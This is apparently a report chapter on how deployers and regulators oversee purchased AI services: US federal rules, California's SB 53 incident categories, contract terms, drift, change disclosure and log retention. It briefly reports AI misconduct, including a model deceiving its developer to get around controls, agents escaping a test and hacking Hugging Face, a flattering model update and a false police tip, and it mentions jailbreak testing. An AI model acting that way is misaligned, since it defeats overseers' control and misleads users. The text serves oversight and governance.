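The US rules place the main duty on the deployer. M-25-21, a memo from the White House budget office (OMB), sets requirements for agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. An agency can't avoid the label by having a person check each decision. The minimum practices include testing before deployment, monitoring for adverse effects, and giving people a way to appeal decisions. Intelligence agencies are exempt, as are small, temporary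 pilots certified by an agency's chief AI officer.

An agency that doesn't comply must safely stop using the AI. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes how agencies responded to the April 2026 deadline. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and retired four others or moved them back to development. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory listed the monitoring protocols as still in development. Several large departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had published no update.

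Other agencies reclassified some services as not high-impact, which exempted them from the requirements. The Department of Energy did this for two Microsoft Copilot services at one laboratory. This may have been correct, since an office assistant is seldom used to make decisions about people's rights. But it shows that an agency can end its duty to monitor an AI service by reclassifying it, even if the agency never monitored the service.

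The requirements for purchased AI are less strict. In M-25-21, OMB encourages agencies "where practicable" to keep testing what they have bought, including in real-world conditions, and to consider contract terms on performance monitoring. The companion memorandum, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), covers the purchase itself. Its directives address performance monitoring, protection against dependence on one vendor, and closing the contract, according to the Digital Government Hub's *OMB M-25-22 Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*.

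### California's incident reports

California regulates the companies that train the largest models. The text of the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its developer must report four kinds of critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

- unauthorised access to the model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that leads to death or injury
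- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

The problems that usually arise with a rented service fall far below these thresholds. Anthropic's misrouted requests and OpenAI's flattering update would not have met them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, in the state's view, even this serious break-in did not meet the reporting threshold.

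California may widen SB 53's narrow scope. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it after the hack (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September, the governor ordered new safety rules that revive parts of a bill he had vetoed two years before (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). Singer, Bateman and colleagues argue in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that California still has to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

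Other states are adding their own versions. The accounting firm KPMG notes that New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and that Illinois will also require yearly independent audits of large developers. New York will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. But Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft federal bill in September that would override state AI laws.

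A deployer has no duty under California's law, but it can use the channel the state must provide for reports from the public. It learns little in return, because the reports are exempt from the state's public records law and the annual summaries that begin in January 2027 will be anonymous and aggregated.

### What a contract can add

A deployer that wants to hear about ordinary faults and updates has to get this from its supplier. These are the main terms to ask for:

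| Term | What to specify | What it won't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes | Which layers count, how many days ahead, who receives the notice | Accidental changes, urgent filter updates |
| Pinned version | The exact model ID and how long it will stay available | Filters, routers, relays, the harness |
| Retention of old versions | How long the old and new versions run side by side | Changes to the servers under both |
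| Right to test | Repeated probes, stored attacks, sharing of results | A seller that recognises the tests |
| Access to logs | Model, route and filter decision for each request | Other customers' traffic |
| Notice of incidents | A deadline, the cause, a list of affected requests | Faults the provider hasn't found |

The overlap between versions has to be long enough for the shop to test the new one. If the shop runs its panel of 340 tasks on both versions and an employee grades each answer in two minutes, grading alone takes about 23 hours. The shop then has to repeat its guardrail tests and perhaps rewrite its prompt. A week might not be enough for this work, but thirty days would be comfortable.

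A shop that sends 200 stored jailbreaks a month to check its filters looks like an attacker in the provider's misuse monitoring. The contract should therefore include the right to run such tests and name the account that will run them.

A list of affected requests can save the most work. Suppose a provider misroutes 0.8% of requests for a month in which the shop has 5,000 conversations with one request each. An employee with the list can review the 40 or so affected conversations, rather than search for them among all 5,000 because the provider's notice mentioned only "degraded performance".

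A small shop has to accept the standard terms of a company the size of OpenAI, though it can compare suppliers' terms before choosing one. A shop that buys through a relay needs the relay to pass on the provider's notices, because its only contract is with the relay. EU law will strengthen the position of firms that sell high-risk systems. Article 25 will require such a firm and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the firm needs to comply.

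### Is drift a breach of contract?

Suppliers have reasons to resist promises about behaviour. Gartner's *AI Model Updates* (2026), which advises technology companies, recommends contracts stating that behavioural drift is a natural characteristic of AI systems and not a breach of warranty. It also suggests setting separate liability caps for autonomous decisions and contractually requiring customers to have a person check critical work.

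Suppliers have good reasons to limit their promises and liability. An unchanged model can give different answers to identical requests, so a supplier can't promise identical output. Many suppliers build on a model that another company can change without asking them. An update that helps most customers may still hurt a few whose prompts depended on the old behaviour. And if a service costs a fraction of a cent per answer, the supplier couldn't afford unlimited liability for every answer.

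The buyer's case rests on its original assessment. The shop approved a service that settled 90% of its test cases and refused every fake refund claim the shop tried. After an unannounced change, nobody knows whether either result still holds, and the shop can't retest in time if it doesn't know about the change. Gartner defines behavioural drift as divergence from the behaviour that was originally tested and validated. Random variation doesn't excuse such a divergence, because a service whose average behaviour has shifted may no longer be the one the shop tested, even though variation around a stable average is compatible with the original results.

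A warranty can allow for chance variation in scores if it tests the service on enough tasks. Suppose the contract lets the shop leave without penalty if the score on an agreed set of tasks falls below 85%. With 50 tasks, an unchanged service with a true success rate of 90% would fail about 12% of the time, which is unfair to the supplier. With 340 tasks, it would fail about 0.1% of the time. Because the tasks are fixed, the supplier isn't held responsible if customers start asking harder questions.

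The two sides are also partly arguing about different things, damages and notice. A supplier can cap the damages it pays and still give notice of changes, and notice is probably worth more to most deployers than larger damages. If a refund assistant misbehaves for a month, the deployer may lose more money from departing customers than any court would award.

### Disclosing every change or only material ones

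Even a provider that accepts a duty to give notice has to decide which changes to announce. The argument for announcing all of them is that a provider can't know what matters to each deployer. It doesn't know, for example, that a shop's filter searches for one particular phrase. Providers also misjudge their own changes, as OpenAI did with its flattering GPT-4o update and Anthropic with a routine load-balancing change. A provider that decides which changes are material also has a reason to classify few of them that way. With a full record, a deployer whose monitor raised an alarm at 3 p.m. could look up what the provider had changed at 2:45.

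Requiring providers to disclose every change has drawbacks. Providers change their systems constantly, and one that made 20 changes a day would send each customer 7,300 notices a year. Customers would soon stop reading them and might miss the one announcing the end of their pinned model. A precise description of a new filter also helps attackers avoid it, and details of how a company runs its servers help competitors.

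California's narrower rule requires developers to publish a transparency report with each new or "substantially modified" frontier model. Large developers define in their own published frameworks how much modification counts as substantial. The report must include the release date, intended uses and restrictions, but does not have to compare the model's behaviour with that of the previous version.

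Providers could largely address both arguments by publishing every change in a machine-readable file, with its time, layer and affected models, and sending alerts only for changes above an agreed threshold. From an entry such as "biology filter updated, 14:00 UTC", a deployer would know when to retest, but an attacker would not learn how to evade the filter. I expect the main objection to be legal, because a complete record would give customers evidence in a dispute.

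### Keeping logs or deleting them

Conversation logs can reveal much more about customers than records of a provider's changes. One argument for keeping them is that some misuse takes months to become visible. If a user collects the parts of a phishing kit over several months, a provider that deletes conversations after 30 days may never have two of the relevant ones at once. Anthropic detected Claude's false police tip about two months after the event, when a 30-day log would no longer have included it. Logs also protect innocent people. The café that claimed four refunds can clear itself more easily if the shop still has the photographs and the full exchange.

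The case for deleting records is that nobody can then steal, leak or demand them. As with referrals to the police, people may stop asking for help if they expect a stranger to read the conversation. EU data protection law forbids companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it. Removing names isn't always enough, because timestamps and details of an agent's activity can identify its user, as Rao and colleagues note, citing earlier research.

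Some business customers have a zero-retention agreement, under which the provider promises not to store their requests and answers after it has replied. The provider can still run filters while it processes a request, and it can see the account, the payments and the volume of traffic. Depending on the agreement, it may also keep the filters' results. But it can't reread a conversation after a complaint, compare this week's requests with last month's, or summarise the traffic later with a tool like Clio. Without stored conversations, Anthropic would have found it much harder to connect the sessions of the 2025 espionage campaign.

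Such an agreement therefore moves the work of detection to the deployer. A hospital that keeps its own traces and knows its own staff may do this better than the provider could, but a reseller with thousands of unknown customers probably won't do it at all, so a provider has good reason to check who is asking before it agrees. The deployer also keeps its own legal duties under such an agreement. If the shop uses a high-risk recruitment service, Article 26 will require it to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, even if the provider deletes its own.

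Providers can also avoid keeping the full text of every conversation. They might delete most conversations after 30 days and keep flagged ones for longer, or store only a list of the dangerous capabilities each account has obtained, as the detector Magnet does. That list is still a record of suspicion about a person, and if the provider has deleted the conversations it was based on, neither the user nor a reviewer can check whether it is accurate.

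### Returning results to the people who approved the service

Monitoring results often go to engineers, although somebody else decided to adopt the service. Gartner recommends giving one executive responsibility for drift, with a budget and the power to act, and advises against leaving the job to engineering. OMB asks agencies to let trained officials accept risks at the lowest appropriate level, preferably officials who are accountable for the results of the work. In the furniture shop, the head of customer service fits both recommendations, since that person is accountable for wrong refunds. The staff on duty at night should still be able to switch off refunds without asking for permission.

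The owner needs a written record of the original approval, including the model version, the permitted uses, the panel score and the results of the guardrail tests. Each later report can then list the same measurements beside the original ones, with their uncertainty. If an employee grades 100 conversations and finds 91 correct, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 95%. An owner who sees only "91%, up from 90%" might wrongly rule out a five-point fall.

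Rao and colleagues list the question of what should trigger a new evaluation among those that the field has not settled. The shop can still set its own criteria before anything goes wrong, when nobody is under pressure to keep the service running:

| Decision | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Reassess | A new model, harness or relay; a confirmed five-point fall on the panel; a new use, tool or language; the loss of a signal such as logs; a year since the last full assessment |
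| Restrict | A guardrail misses attacks that it used to stop; one kind of task fails repeatedly; the cause of a harmful change is still unknown after a week |
| Withdraw | Serious harm that no restriction would prevent; a supplier that won't explain a serious incident; staff checks that cost more than the service saves |

The yearly assessment matters because every monitor misses some changes, and a year without detected problems may only mean that nobody tested the right topic. Restrictions should match the problem. If the assistant starts to mishandle cases involving damaged goods, staff can take over those cases while it continues to track parcels.

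According to AGORA's *Memo 25-21*, federal agencies must have a plan to stop using high-impact AI that performs poorly until it complies again, and must give it up if they can't adequately reduce the risk. An organisation should require a suspended service to pass the same tests as for its original approval before bringing it back, because a lower standard could let through a service that the organisation would have rejected the first time.

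The person who chose the service may be reluctant to admit that it has got worse, so someone else should be able to demand a reassessment. The same applies to a decision that a service no longer needs close monitoring. If OMB presumes a use to be high-impact, an agency official must give the chief AI officer written documentation before treating it as anything else. The shop could likewise ask for a written reason signed by someone who doesn't run the assistant.

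Before it stops using the service, the shop needs enough staff, or a second supplier it has already tested, to answer customers from the first day. It should revoke the old API keys, export the traces it still needs for open disputes, and have the supplier confirm what it will delete and when.
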